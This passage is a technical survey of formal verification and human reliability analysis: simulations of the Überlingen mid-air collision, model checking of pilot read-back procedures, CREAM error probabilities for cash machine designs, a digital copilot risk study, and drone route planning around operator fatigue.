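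Clancey and colleagues ran the accident scenario 100 times to test its sensitivity, and then reduced its variety. In some early runs, the simulated controller called the Boeing instead of the Tupolev or told the Tupolev to climb. They changed the aircraft's arrival heights and the controller's rule for choosing an aircraft so that TCAS would tell the Tupolev to climb and the controller would tell it to descend, as happened on the night of the collision. They also fixed the descent speeds to match the recorded ones. These changes made the runs comparable, but they also mean that the share of runs ending in a collision doesn't estimate how likely the accident was.

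### Ten runs of the same scenario

Rungta and colleagues report ten runs, in which a vertical gap of less than 100 feet counts as a collision:

| Runs | When the controller calls the Tupolev | What the Tupolev does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Before the traffic advisory | Descends early, so TCAS tells the Boeing to climb | No collision |
| 9 | Between the two advisories | Starts down 5 seconds before the resolution advisory | Gap of over 200 feet |
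| 5, 8 | Between the two advisories | Starts down at the moment of the resolution advisory | Collision |
| 4, 7 | Between the two advisories | Starts down 4 or 5 seconds after the resolution advisory | Gap of just over 100 feet |
| 6, 10 | About 10 seconds after the resolution advisory | Stays level while the Boeing descends | Gap of over 600 feet |

The Tupolev is safe in the model if the controller calls early, because TCAS can take its descent into account. It is also safe if he calls late, because the Boeing has already dropped out of the way. The dangerous descents begin within a few seconds of the resolution advisory, in a window of less than ten seconds. Clancey (2014), in *Simulating Cognitive Complexity in Work Systems*, concludes that the system is most vulnerable when a controller steps in a few seconds before TCAS issues its resolution advisory. Clancey and the other developers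 had not seen such sensitivity to timing in two decades of building Brahms models. They had not designed this model to study timing, and realised only after a year that they could use it to do so.

Ten runs, two of which ended in a collision, are too few to estimate the model's collision rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 and 56 percent. The close match to the real collision is also less impressive than it looks. The simulated aircraft follow the recorded descents, so any run in which the Tupolev starts down at the right moment is bound to resemble the accident.

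The pilots are the least realistic part of the simulation. The scenario sets the Tupolev's crew in advance to disregard the resolution advisory, so it leaves out the argument in the cockpit. For the two runs with the late call, Rungta and colleagues suggest that a reader might imagine the crew discussing the advisory at length, and concede that nobody knows what the real crew would have done without the controller. The simulated controller also always finished handing over the Airbus after the resolution advisory, while the real one had finished before the traffic advisory.

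### Connecting Brahms to a model checker

A simulation tries only some of the possible timings, while a model checker could in principle try them all. Researchers had already checked models of human teamwork. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) recount in *Plenty to FRET About* that some had verified missions shared by astronauts and robots this way, and others had used Brahms to describe such teamwork.

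Rungta and colleagues had first connected Brahms to Java PathFinder, a NASA model checker for Java programs. Java PathFinder stored every state it reached, and a Brahms state includes every belief and activity of every agent, so memory ran out quickly. The connection also covered only part of the Brahms language. For Überlingen they used stateless model checking, which keeps no record of the states it has visited. They altered the Brahms simulator to try each possible duration in turn wherever it would normally pick one at random. Each complete path is the same as one simulation run, and the program can save the paths in a database for later analysis.

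One path took about 15 minutes to generate. Rungta and colleagues estimated that generating all of them would take a few weeks. That seems optimistic, because the gap between an activity's shortest and longest durations was anywhere from 2 seconds to a few hundred. Two activities with 100 possible durations each give 10,000 paths, which would take 104 days to generate on one machine. They therefore tried only the minimum, median and maximum duration of each activity.

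About a third of the paths ended in a collision. Some contained sequences that had not appeared in the simulation runs, including the real one, in which the controller hands over the Airbus before the traffic advisory and the aircraft still collide. In other paths, the early handover left him time to detect and resolve the conflict. The late Airbus therefore made the controller's position worse but was not enough to cause the accident.

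The figure of one third does not measure risk, because it gives an activity's longest duration the same weight as its median, although extreme durations may be rare. Trying only three values per activity can also miss collisions that depend on a few seconds. If a telephone attempt can last from 20 to 200 seconds, the search tries 20, 110 and 200, and can miss a dangerous window less than ten seconds wide unless another activity shifts the timing into it. The search was good at finding ways to collide, but finding none would not have proved a scenario safe. Rungta and colleagues proposed passing the saved paths to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, once the model included probabilities for the telephones, the alarm and the second controller.

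### Passing a heading between three people

The other approach uses a far smaller scenario and searches it completely. The extended task language from the previous section is called EOFM with communications (EOFMC). Its *com* operator represents one person sending a message and one or more others receiving it at the same instant. The message can be speech or a gesture, such as pointing at a display, and each recipient stores what they received in a separate variable. Two pilots can therefore understand different headings from the same radio call.

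Bolton and Bass (2013), in *Evaluating Human-Human Communication Protocols with Miscommunication Generation and Model Checking*, used this to generate errors automatically. Their software adds a faulty version of every message in the task model, in which the speaker can say any of the possible values and each listener can hear any of them, whatever the speaker said. A counter records how many faulty messages have occurred, up to a maximum set by the analyst. A faulty message counts once even if both pilots mishear it in the same way, so a shared mishearing adds no more to the count than a mishearing by one pilot.

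The example is again the controller's new heading. A heading has only four possible values, one correct and three incorrect, which keeps the model small. The property to prove is that whenever the crew have finished changing the heading, the cockpit window shows the heading the controller intended.

Bolton (2015), in *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation*, checked three procedures, each a repair of the one before:

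- **Read back, then set.** The controller gives the heading, and the pilot monitoring reads it back until the controller is satisfied. The pilot flying then dials it in. The pilot monitoring points to the window and reads the heading aloud, and the pilot flying engages it if it matches what they heard from the controller.
- **Set, then read back.** The pilot flying dials the heading in at once. If it differs from what the pilot monitoring heard, the pilot monitoring asks the controller to repeat it. Otherwise the pilot monitoring reads the dialled heading back, and the pilot flying engages it only when the controller is satisfied.
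- **Set, read back, confirm.** The pilots settle any difference between themselves, without the radio. After their read-back, the controller reads the clearance out once more, and the pilots compare it with the window before engaging.

The model checker SAL took less than three seconds for each check. The number of states it visited is in brackets:

| Procedure | No miscommunication | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
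|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read back, then set | Proved (6,410) | Fails (75,450) | – | – |
| Set, then read back | Proved (6,282) | Proved (60,207) | Fails (131,614) | – |
| Set, read back, confirm | Proved (25,893) | Proved (35,043) | Proved (144,305) | Fails (262,423) |

"Read back, then set" can fail when the pilot flying mishears the controller and the pilot monitoring does not. The pilot monitoring reads back the correct heading, so the controller is satisfied. The pilot flying then dials in the wrong heading, hears the pilot monitoring read it from the window, and engages it because it matches what they remember. The read-back did not check what the pilot flying, who set the dial, had heard.

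"Set, then read back" closes this gap because the pilots compare what each of them heard, then read the heading on the dial back to the controller. It fails only if both pilots mishear the heading as the same wrong one and the controller then mishears their read-back as the correct one. "Set, read back, confirm" fails if those errors occur and both pilots then mishear the controller's final call as the same wrong heading.

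If each of these mishearings had an independent chance of one in a hundred, the three failures would have probabilities of one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million. Independence is doubtful, because a controller who has just given a heading expects to hear it, and pilots who have dialled in a heading expect to hear that one. The method assigns no probabilities and treats mishearing a number as a similar-sounding one the same as any other mishearing. Bolton suggests leaving out the least likely errors, which would also shrink the search, since the number of states grows exponentially with the number of miscommunications allowed.

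### What a read-back can recover

A read-back gives a misheard clearance a recovery path to the correct one. Bolton proved more than the existence of such a path. With at most one miscommunication, every path through "set, then read back" that finishes ends with the right heading. Bolton also proved that every path finishes, which depends on limiting the number of errors. The pilots and the controller start again only when a comparison fails, and once the allowed errors are used up, every message arrives intact. Without a limit, the model would contain a path on which they mishear one another forever.

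Incident records show that misunderstandings are common. Bolton cites Billings and Reynard, who found problems with the transfer of information in 73 percent of more than 12,000 air traffic incident reports. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that inadequate communication was a cause in a third of approach and landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. These figures don't measure how well read-backs work, because an error that a read-back catches usually produces no incident to report.

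Altitude deviations show the limits of read-backs more clearly. The MD-88 captain and the 1989 crew whose aircraft climbed instead of descending had both set the right altitude, and a read-back would have been correct. The error lay in what the autopilot did next. The 1989 crew found out only when the controller asked how high they were. Asking for the altitude checks the aircraft's actual height against the clearance, which an exchange about the clearance alone cannot do.

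At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew also heard the controller correctly and descended towards the altitude he intended. A property like Bolton's, with an altitude in place of the heading, would therefore have held until the collision. The crew did not acknowledge the controller's first instruction, and he did not pick up the calls from Karlsruhe. Bolton's method cannot generate such failures because its miscommunications always deliver some value to the listener, and Bolton leaves messages that never arrive to future work. The Brahms model does include failed calls, but the search covered only a small part of its possible timings.

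More checking also takes time. "Set, read back, confirm" needs at least three transmissions before the aircraft turns. The controller's first call to the Tupolev lasted nearly eight seconds. Three calls of that length, starting when the first one did, would have left 19 seconds before the collision, minus the time to work the dial. Bolton acknowledges this trade-off and leaves open how many read-backs are best. For an urgent instruction, a crew has to act first and confirm afterwards, as the Tupolev's crew did.

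### Repairs that no protocol lists

People in conversation repair misunderstandings in ways that no written procedure anticipates, such as objecting, asking again, or hearing doubt in a voice. In the counterexample to "read back, then set", the pilot monitoring remembers the correct heading, reads a different one aloud from the window, and raises no objection. A real pilot might well have spoken up. On this view, the model checker has found a fault in a modelled crew that can't repair misunderstandings as people do.

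The counterexample is still a fair criticism of the procedure, because no step tells the pilot monitoring to compare the window with their own memory. Bolton added the missing repair to the next version. EOFMC can leave the course of a conversation open where it is hard to write down. In "set, read back, confirm", the pilots' discussion of a disagreement is a single step that can end with either pilot's heading, including the wrong one. The proof for up to two miscommunications covers both endings, so it does not depend on how the pilots argue or who usually wins. It would not cover a crew who settled on a third heading or failed to agree.

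An analyst also cannot assume that the talk a model leaves out would only have helped. At Überlingen, the unscripted talk included the copilot's attempts to point out the order to climb, but also the controller's repeated instruction and the wrong position he gave for the other aircraft. Clancey and colleagues chose Brahms because it represents practice as well as official procedure, yet their model leaves out the discussion in the Tupolev's cockpit. That discussion lasted about six seconds, from the copilot's remark to the second push on the control column. In the simulations, a timing difference of about six seconds separated a collision from a narrow miss.

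An analyst could treat that discussion the way Bolton treated the disagreement over a heading, and let it end in a climb or a descent after any delay. A model checker would then find the collision immediately. Adding read-backs would not remove it, because nobody had misheard anything. The crew would need a rule for choosing between the two orders, and the BFU found the regulations on this point incomplete and partly contradictory.

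## Putting probabilities on operator error at a bank machine

Bolton's miscommunication software treats every mishearing alike, and the search of the Apache helicopter task has the same limitation. The search found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire, but it produces the same kind of counterexample for an error that pilots make every month as for one that no pilot will ever make. A team with only enough money to prevent five of the errors could not use these results to decide which five.

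To choose, the team needs a probability for each error. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous systems have estimated such probabilities for decades, a practice called human reliability analysis. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) combines these estimates with a search for errors. It applies the method to two cash machine designs, one of which makes it easy for customers to leave their cards behind.

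### Errors as broken task rules

The method builds on the software from the helicopter study. Bolton and colleagues let the modelled person break EOFM's rules for moving between Ready, Executing and Done, and also enter or remember the wrong thing. At a cash machine, the errors might look like this:

| Error | What happens in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A step starts when it should not | The customer types the amount before the PIN |
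| Omission | A step becomes Done when it should not | The customer walks off without the card |
| Restart | An activity begins again when it should not | The customer types half the PIN and starts over |
| Delay | A step stays in its state when it should move on | The customer looks at the PIN screen and does nothing |
| Substitution | An action carries the wrong value, or the right value goes to the wrong action | The customer types the PIN as the amount |
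| Misremembrance | The person stores a wrong value, or stores the right one in the wrong place | The customer wrongly remembers taking the cash |

This scheme comes from Bolton (2017), *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*. Of the two older schemes in wide use, Erik Hollnagel's classifies errors by what an observer sees, such as an omitted, repeated or premature action, and James Reason's classifies them by cause, such as an interruption or a more familiar habit taking over. Bolton argued that both descriptions can be derived from the point at which a person departs from the task model. A customer who walks off without the card has visibly omitted a step, and the broken rule shows what the customer failed to attend to. Bolton's group had earlier built an error generator on each older scheme, and each generator missed a failure that the other found.

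One of those failures was in a model of a radiation therapy machine. Bolton and colleagues allowed the operator at most one error, anywhere in the task. The model checker found a sequence in which the operator selects the wrong treatment mode, corrects it too quickly for the machine to keep up, and then administers a treatment that exposes the patient to harmful radiation. A designer listing likely errors by hand might have dismissed the wrong mode because the operator can correct it, but here the correction is part of the path to the accident. The result shows that the method can find an error its user did not specify, although engineers already knew of this kind of fault. A similar one contributed to massive overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s.

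The search covered 702,048 states in 2.7 seconds. When the modelled machine checked its power level before allowing treatment, no single error could cause the harm. A similar analysis of a pain medication pump took about three and a half hours and found that a single wrong entry could make the pump deliver the wrong prescription.

The analyst has to limit the number of errors, because a person who can break any rule at any time can do almost anything. In tests on tasks with one, two and four actions, the number of states grew roughly in proportion to this limit, up to 16 errors. But the limit is a crude substitute for probability. With a limit of one, the search includes a single error that may happen once in a million attempts but excludes a pair of errors that may happen together once in a thousand.

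### From working conditions to a number

Bolton and colleagues took their probabilities from the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which Hollnagel published in 1998. They preferred it to older methods, which in their view generally treat a human error like an equipment failure and neglect the person's circumstances. In CREAM, an analyst rates nine working conditions for each task:

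- the quality of the organisation
- the conditions of work
- the support that the machine gives the person
- the procedures
- the number of simultaneous goals
- the time available
- the time of day
- the person's experience
- the collaboration within the team

CREAM also divides mental work into four functions: observation (taking in information), interpretation (understanding it), planning (deciding what to do), and execution (doing it).

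The basic version of the original method used the ratings to place the person in one of four control modes, each with a range of error probabilities. The range was 0.000005 to 0.01 for strategic control, the best mode, and 0.1 to 1 for scrambled control, the worst. The extended version started with a nominal probability for one of 13 types of failure and multiplied it by weights for the conditions.

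*Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008) compared the basic and extended versions of CREAM for all 31,104 possible combinations of ratings. All 13 extended probabilities fell within the basic range in less than 1 percent of the combinations. On average across combinations, almost 70 percent of the 13 fell within it. *Screening, sensitivity, and uncertainty for the CREAM method of Human Reliability Analysis* (Bedford, Bayley and Revie, 2013) concluded that the basic ranges were too narrow and proposed a new screening method.

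Bolton and colleagues use a formula from this revision. Each condition counts as 1 if it improves performance, −1 if it reduces it and 0 if it does neither. If S is the sum of the nine ratings, the human error probability is

P = 10^(C + aS² + bS + c),

where C is the base-10 logarithm of a nominal error probability for the function, and a, b and c are fitted coefficients. For execution with S = 4, the exponent is −2.4120 + 0.0065 × 16 − 0.2860 × 4 + 0.4079 = −3.0441, so P is about 0.0009, or one error in 1,100 opportunities. The same calculation for the other functions and for worse conditions gives:

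| Function | C | a | b | c | P if S = 4 | P if S = 0 | P if S = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | −2.0775 | 0.0055 | −0.2458 | 0.2840 | 0.0020 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| Interpretation | −1.3495 | 0.0041 | −0.2046 | 0.2244 | 0.013 | 0.075 | 0.57 |
| Planning | −2.0000 | 0.0052 | −0.2828 | 0.4019 | 0.0023 | 0.025 | 0.41 |
| Execution | −2.4120 | 0.0065 | −0.2860 | 0.4079 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 | 0.18 |

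Moving the ratings from S = 4 to S = 0 makes an execution error eleven times as likely. Neutral ratings give a higher probability than the nominal one, because CREAM's weights raise probabilities more than they lower them. For execution, the nominal value is 0.0039 and the value at S = 0 is 0.0099. If an analyst gives no ratings, Bolton's software uses the nominal value, so an unrated task looks safer than one with neutral ratings.

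The coefficients are given to four decimal places, but they are not that precise. Bedford and Bayley set C at the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the nominal probabilities for each function. For observation, the largest of these is 70 times the smallest, so the nominal value for a particular kind of observation error may be more than eight times higher or lower than the midpoint. They describe the sum S as an approximation to CREAM's own weights. The formula therefore condenses CREAM's tables and adds no new observations of people making errors. Bedford and Bayley note that Hollnagel presented those tables as plausible rather than definitive.

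### Two cash machines

To bring these probabilities into the task model, Bolton and colleagues gave each task four small modules, one for each CREAM function. At every step, each module randomly signals either an error, with probability P, or no error. The modelled person makes the correct move only if the relevant modules signal no error. If one does signal an error, the person can make a wrong move of the matching kind:

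| Function in error | Effect on the task |
|---|---|
| Observation | The person stores something wrong in memory |
| Interpretation | The person starts, repeats or ends an activity against its stated conditions |
| Planning | The person makes any wrong move between activity states, including starting out of order |
| Execution | The person omits, delays, inserts or replaces a physical action |

The software translates the task into a Markov decision process for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker that Rungta and colleagues had hoped to use on the Überlingen collision. The cash machine task is 76 lines long, and its translation is 834.

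The modelled customer inserts the card, enters the PIN, enters an amount, and takes the cash and card as the machine offers them. The customer considers the last step complete once they believe they have the cash. One machine pays out the cash before returning the card, and the other returns the card first. Paying out the cash first can lead to a postcompletion error, in which a person achieves the main goal and forgets a remaining step. Bolton and colleagues set S to 4, the lowest sum that normally corresponds to strategic control, because most people know cash machines well.

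They first tried exact probabilistic model checking, but a workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory ran out after more than 24 hours. They then turned to statistical model checking, in which the program generates random runs of the model, counts how many end in failure, and reports an estimate with a confidence interval. With 25,000 runs, it took 37 seconds to estimate that a customer leaves something in the cash-first machine in 7.33 percent of withdrawals, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 6.90 to 7.76. The time grew in proportion to the number of runs, so halving the width of the interval, which requires four times as many runs, would take about two and a half minutes.

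An exact check can find the highest or lowest probability over all policies, but PRISM's statistical check uses random runs that give the available choices equal probability. Its estimate therefore applies to a customer who is equally likely to choose each option, and a customer with a consistent bad habit could do worse.

| Outcome | Cash-first machine | Card-first machine |
|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves the card | 4.5% | about 3% |
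| Customer leaves the cash | about 3% | about 3% |
| Either | 7.3% | 6.4% |

Bolton and colleagues report the 4.5, 7.3 and 6.4 percent figures and describe the other three values as similar to one another. The approximate entries follow by subtraction, because the modelled machines never hold out the card and the cash at the same time. The ranking is as they expected, but the better design cuts the overall failure rate by only about an eighth, and the 99 percent intervals for the two totals nearly overlap.

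Bolton and colleagues checked their prediction of 4.5 percent against studies by Ratwani and Trafton, in which people made postcompletion errors about 5 percent of the time when the interface encouraged such errors. They found no clear figure for cash machines in the literature, so the check compares one number with an average from other tasks. It also depends on the choice of S. With S = 3, the four error probabilities would each be 50 to 80 percent higher, and with S = 5 they would be about a third to two-fifths lower. If the prediction changed in proportion, it would be 7 or 8 percent with S = 3 and about 3 percent with S = 5.

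The other predictions are harder to believe. The card-first machine pays out only after the customer has taken the card, so a customer who leaves the card behind also leaves without the money. In the model, this happens in roughly one withdrawal in thirty. Bolton and colleagues concede that their predictions seem high. They suggest that planning errors may be rarer in such a familiar task and note that an analyst can set a function's error probability to zero. Their definition of failure may also inflate the predictions, since it counts a customer who turns back a second later to collect the card.

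The method suits only a machine that reacts directly to its user, because the user is the model's only source of randomness. The model treats actions as instantaneous, so it could not include slow gear doors or a machine that keeps a forgotten card after a set time. The method also cannot assign probabilities to Bolton's read-back procedures, because CREAM has no theory of how likely people are to mishear one another.

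### Old habits on new keys

In *Negative Transfer in Task-based Human Reliability Analysis* (2023), Bolton, Riabova and colleagues later extended the method to design changes. Negative transfer occurs when a skill learned on an old interface leads a person to do the wrong thing on a new one. The researchers modelled an experiment by Besnard and Cacitti in which ten people sorted fruit into boxes using four keys. After the participants had learned the task, the experimenters changed what each key did.

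The model keeps the old use of each key alongside the new one. At every step it computes a similarity score, the share of the old action's conditions that hold at that moment. It then lowers S in proportion to the score, by at most 2. If a planning error occurs, the person presses the old key. When S starts at 9, its most favourable value, this raises the probability of a planning error from about 0.0002 to at most 0.0005.

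| Keys | Predicted average errors | Observed average | Observed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.84 | 0.7 | 0 to 3 |
| Swapped | 2.29 | 2.3 | 2 to 15 |

Bolton and colleagues call both predictions accurate, but the prediction for the original keys is more than two and a half times the observed average. The prediction for the swapped keys almost matches the reported average, but the observed figures for those keys can't all be right. If ten people each made at least two errors and one of them made 15, the average would be at least 3.3. The model correctly predicts that swapping the keys increases errors, but it greatly understates the increase. Predicted errors rise by a quarter, while the reported average more than triples.

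The extra detail also slowed the analysis. The check took 24 seconds for the original keys, 30 seconds with one old habit in the model, and 215 seconds with four. Bolton and colleagues regard one old habit as the more typical case.

### A digital copilot for private pilots

*Quantifying the Safety Benefits of a Digital Copilot in General Aviation* (Burns, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2018) used human reliability analysis without a model checker, and tied its probabilities to accident records. It evaluated a prototype app from MITRE, a US research organisation, that answers spoken questions, reads checklists aloud and warns pilots when, for example, they are about to taxi across a line without clearance. No accident statistics existed for flights with the app, so the researchers had to predict its effect.

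The analysis divides a flight into eight phases and uses a list of 38 pilot errors compiled by hand. Event trees show the sequences that lead to an accident, and fault trees show the combinations of errors and outside events that cause each failure. Each error is one of three types, depending on whether the action requires reasoning (K), following a rule (R) or a practised skill (S). The probability of an error is the nominal value for its type, multiplied by factors for stress, complexity and available time. Four experts agreed on the factors.

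The standard nominal values came from a method for nuclear plants, where crews are larger and have more time to respond. Burns and colleagues replaced them with values derived from five years of US accident statistics: K = 0.0003, R = 0.0000015 and S = 0.00000025. For example, a takeoff accident can happen when the crew fails to make sure that the runway is long enough and then fails to abandon the takeoff. The factors for these failures are 4 and 5, so if the failures are independent, the probability is (4 × 0.0003) × (5 × 0.0003), or about 1.8 in a million takeoffs.

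The resulting model produced 767 accidents a year, compared with 734 in the statistics, and was within about 20 percent of the recorded figure in each of 14 accident categories. This agreement is weaker support for the model than it seems, because the three nominal values came from the same statistics, and experts had also estimated how often hazards such as bad weather or other traffic were present.

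For the effect of the app, 26 private and commercial pilots rated the workload of each action from 0 to 20. They then rated 19 of the actions again, imagining that they had the app. None had flown with it, and they worked from a written briefing. The app lowered the ratings by 2.2 points on average, and the pilots agreed closely. Burns and colleagues then multiplied each error probability by

w = exp(−0.56 × reduction in workload),

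so a one-point reduction cuts the error probability by 43 percent, and the average reduction of 2.2 points cuts it by about 71 percent. They obtained the constant 0.56 by fitting a curve to the combined factors for stress, complexity and time, of which the model contained only six different values. No measurement of pilots' errors at different workloads entered the fit.

The model predicts that if every private pilot used the app, there would be 40 percent fewer accidents and 66 percent fewer fatal ones. The reductions shrank to 10 and 25 percent when Burns and colleagues used the lower quartile of the pilots' ratings for each action, and grew to 49 and 77 percent with the upper quartile. The revised model has the same event trees as the original, so it omits accidents that the app itself might cause, such as when a pilot relies on a warning that never comes. The earlier cases suggest that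 an analyst should look for such accidents.

The detailed results are more useful than the totals. The app reduced workload most for following the taxi route, where its factor w was 0.09, but errors there cause very few accidents. It reduced workload least for keeping control during the approach, where w was 0.54, yet this produced one of the largest reductions in risk. The largest contributor to accidents was loss of control on landing, which the app did not reduce because it only gives information. A designer who looked only at workload would have chosen the wrong features to improve.

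### When a ranking can survive bad numbers

These probabilities are all based on expert ratings, tables from the 1990s, or both. The usual defense is that wrong absolute values can still produce a correct ranking. Bolton and colleagues argue that analysts can act as long as they know which condition is more likely to lead to failure. Burns and colleagues expect bias to affect their rankings less than the absolute values, since a pilot who is too optimistic about the app will presumably be too optimistic about every action.

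The reply is strongest when comparing two designs of the same task. Both cash machines have the same customer, the same four error probabilities and nearly the same steps. If the true probabilities were all ten times lower, both failure rates would fall, but the customer would still have one more way to forget the card at the cash-first machine. That difference comes from the order of the steps, which the analyst knows exactly.

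It is less convincing for ranking different kinds of error, which the helicopter team would need to do. In this scheme, remembering a wrong location is an observation error and firing by mistake is an execution error. At S = 4, the formula makes the observation error about 2.3 times as likely as the execution error. But the nominal probabilities for observation errors alone vary by a factor of 70, so the order could easily reverse for these two errors.

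A uniform bias can also change a ranking. Suppose the app prevents 46 of 100 accidents from one action (w = 0.54) and 54 of 60 from another (w = 0.1). If the pilots had underrated every benefit by about 1.2 points, each w would halve, and the app would prevent 73 accidents from the first action and 57 from the second. The app would then prevent more accidents from the first action than from the second.

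Absolute probabilities also depend on what counts as an error. The CREAM formula gives 0.0009 for an execution error under good conditions, about 3,600 times the value that Burns and colleagues found for a practised skill. Accident statistics contain only the errors that nobody corrected in time, so probabilities derived from them already account for the pilot's recovery. The CREAM formula estimates how often a person makes the error, corrected or not, so the model has to include recovery separately. An analyst who mixed the two kinds of probability in one model could misestimate the risk by orders of magnitude.

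There is some evidence that CREAM can produce good absolute probabilities. Bolton and colleagues report that an earlier method, which combined CREAM with PRISM and a model of a community pharmacy, accurately predicted the probability of undesirable outcomes at the pharmacy. In that method, an analyst chose the likely type of failure for each task by hand instead of generating the errors with software.

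Another response to doubtful numbers is to draw them from records and state how uncertain they are. *Robust data driven human reliability analysis using credal networks* (Morais et al., 2021) took combinations of human factors from a database of major accidents and applied them to work on storage tanks on offshore oil and gas vessels. A credal network is a web of conditional probabilities that can be intervals instead of single values, so gaps in the data widen the intervals in the result. If the interval for one error lies wholly above the interval for another, the first error is more likely for every value the data allow. If the intervals overlap, the analyst needs more data before deciding which error to prevent first. A database of accidents still omits the times people made the same errors and recovered.

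## Planning a drone's route around its operator's fatigue

The cash machine study used a Markov decision process to estimate how often a finished design would fail. Such a model can also produce a design, because its best policy is a complete set of instructions for the machine. Designers optimised the newest collision-avoidance logic this way, against a model of the pilot. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) planned routes for a surveillance drone whose operator gets tired, takes bad pictures and sometimes chooses the road. The same example appears in a journal article by Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2016), *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, and in a survey, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023).

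### One drone and one operator

The drone flies over a road network with six waypoints, w1 to w6, and nine points along the roads between them, r1 to r9. Parts of the map are restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. The operator mainly steers the camera, but also chooses the next road at w2, w5 and w6. The automation flies the drone and chooses the road everywhere else.

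The operator model is a Markov chain, so it contains probabilities but no choices. At each waypoint it works as follows:

1. The operator's workload is low or high, with equal probability.
2. The picture is good with a probability that depends on the workload, for example 0.9 if it is low and 0.8 if it is high. A more proficient operator has higher values.
3. A counter goes up by one with each picture. Once it reaches a threshold, such as 10 pictures, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by a discount, such as 0.7.
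4. If the picture is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again. If it is good, the drone leaves, and at w2, w5 and w6 the operator picks each road with a fixed probability.

The drone model has 63 states, made up of the six waypoints, eight angles of approach to each, and the nine road points. The drone and operator models run side by side and share the actions "loiter" and "fly", so the drone cannot leave a waypoint until the operator is satisfied. Together they form a Markov decision process with about 60,000 states, in which only the automation has choices. PRISM can handle models with up to ten billion states.

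Feng and colleagues had no data on a real operator. They call their numbers for the operator "fictional", though they chose them to follow trends in the literature. In one study of long watching tasks, people's response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 percent of their initial value. A discount of 0.7 roughly matches that level, but the model turns the decline into a single sudden drop. Its counter also never goes down, so a tired operator never recovers, even after a break.

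### Finding the best route

PRISM's web page *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* includes the code for the models and enough detail to retrace one result by hand. The mission is to visit w1, w2 and w6, starting at w1, quickly and with as few visits to restricted zones as possible. Each flight leg between neighbouring points takes 60 time units, and each repeated circle takes 10. The code doesn't specify how often the operator picks each option. Suppose that at w2 the operator picks r7, which leads through a restricted zone, half the time, and r5, r6 and r9 one time in six each.

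The quickest plan is to fly to w2 first, which takes two legs. The operator's choice there determines what happens next:

- **r7:** The drone flies through the zone to w6, which takes three legs.
- **r9:** The drone flies back to w1 and around the other side to w6. This takes five legs and avoids the zone.
- **r5 or r6:** These roads lead away from w6, so the drone turns round at the road point. It is back at w2 after two legs, and the operator chooses again.

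If x is the average number of legs from w2 to w6, then

x = 1/2 × 3 + 1/6 × 5 + 1/3 × (2 + x), so x = 4.5.

The whole mission takes 6.5 legs on average, or 390 time units, and repeated circles add about 5. The chance z of flying through the zone satisfies z = 1/2 + z/3, so z = 0.75.

The safest plan differs only when the operator picks r7. Since r7 itself lies outside the zone, the drone can turn round there too, and it keeps returning to w2 until the operator picks r9. The average number of legs from w2 is now y, where

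y = 1/6 × 5 + 5/6 × (2 + y), so y = 15.

This mission takes 17 legs, or 1,020 time units, and repeated circles add about 22.

| Plan | Time by hand | Time reported by Feng and colleagues | Average zone visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest | 395 | About 400 | 0.75 |
| Safest | 1,042 | At least 1,040 | 0 |

PRISM does this kind of calculation for every state of the model. It sets each state's value to the best that any available choice can achieve, given the values of the states that follow, and repeats this until the values converge. With two objectives, the best plan depends on how much time avoiding a zone visit is worth. If it is worth less than about 860 time units, the quickest plan beats the safest one. The drone can also choose between the two plans at random, which gives average times and numbers of visits between theirs. The best achievable combinations of time and visits form a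 Pareto curve, on which neither objective can improve unless the other gets worse. The operator can pick a point on this curve, and PRISM then generates the plan for it.

### How much fatigue matters

A rested operator in this example gets a good picture 85 percent of the time on average, so repeated circles add 10 × 0.15/0.85, or about 1.8 time units per stop. A tired operator succeeds 59.5 percent of the time, which raises the added time to 6.8 units. The difference is a twelfth of one flight leg, so fatigue will rarely change which road is best. The quickest plan also needs only three or four pictures on average, while the operator tires after ten.

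Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their Pareto curves. Fatigue shifted the curves less than the operator's basic accuracy did, and the operator's choice of roads shifted them most. In their example, the plans for individual operators also depend on road choices. If the operator always avoids the zones, the most fuel-efficient plan visits w6 first and takes eight legs, while the best plan for an operator who always picks r7 at w2 takes five legs and goes through a zone.

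The small effect of fatigue depends on how much time a bad picture is assumed to add. If a repeated circle took as long as a flight leg, a tired operator would add 30 time units per stop, which would favor routes with fewer stops.

### An operator who may choose anything

An analyst may not know how often an operator picks each road, so Feng and colleagues also modelled the mission as a stochastic two-player game, in which the drone's plan has to work against every possible sequence of operator choices. Because an operator with complete control could keep the drone from ever finishing, they added a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the automation. This probability is easier to measure than the operator's road habits because it does not depend on the map.

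The more the operator delegated, the faster the drone finished. Feng and colleagues report a worst-case average of about 3,500 time units for an operator who never delegates, but the published code does not support a finite figure. If the drone goes to w6 first, the operator can keep choosing r3 both there and at w5. Since r3 connects only those two waypoints, the drone never reaches w2. If it goes to w2 first, the operator can trap it between w2 and w5 in the same way. The reported figure may come from a calculation that stopped early or from a different version of the model.

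The code for the game also has an error that counts both possible outcomes as a good picture when a tired operator has a high workload. With the numbers above, a tired operator therefore succeeds about 82 percent of the time instead of 60. If Feng and colleagues used this version for their published results, the game understates the effect of fatigue. The code for the Markov decision process does not have this error.

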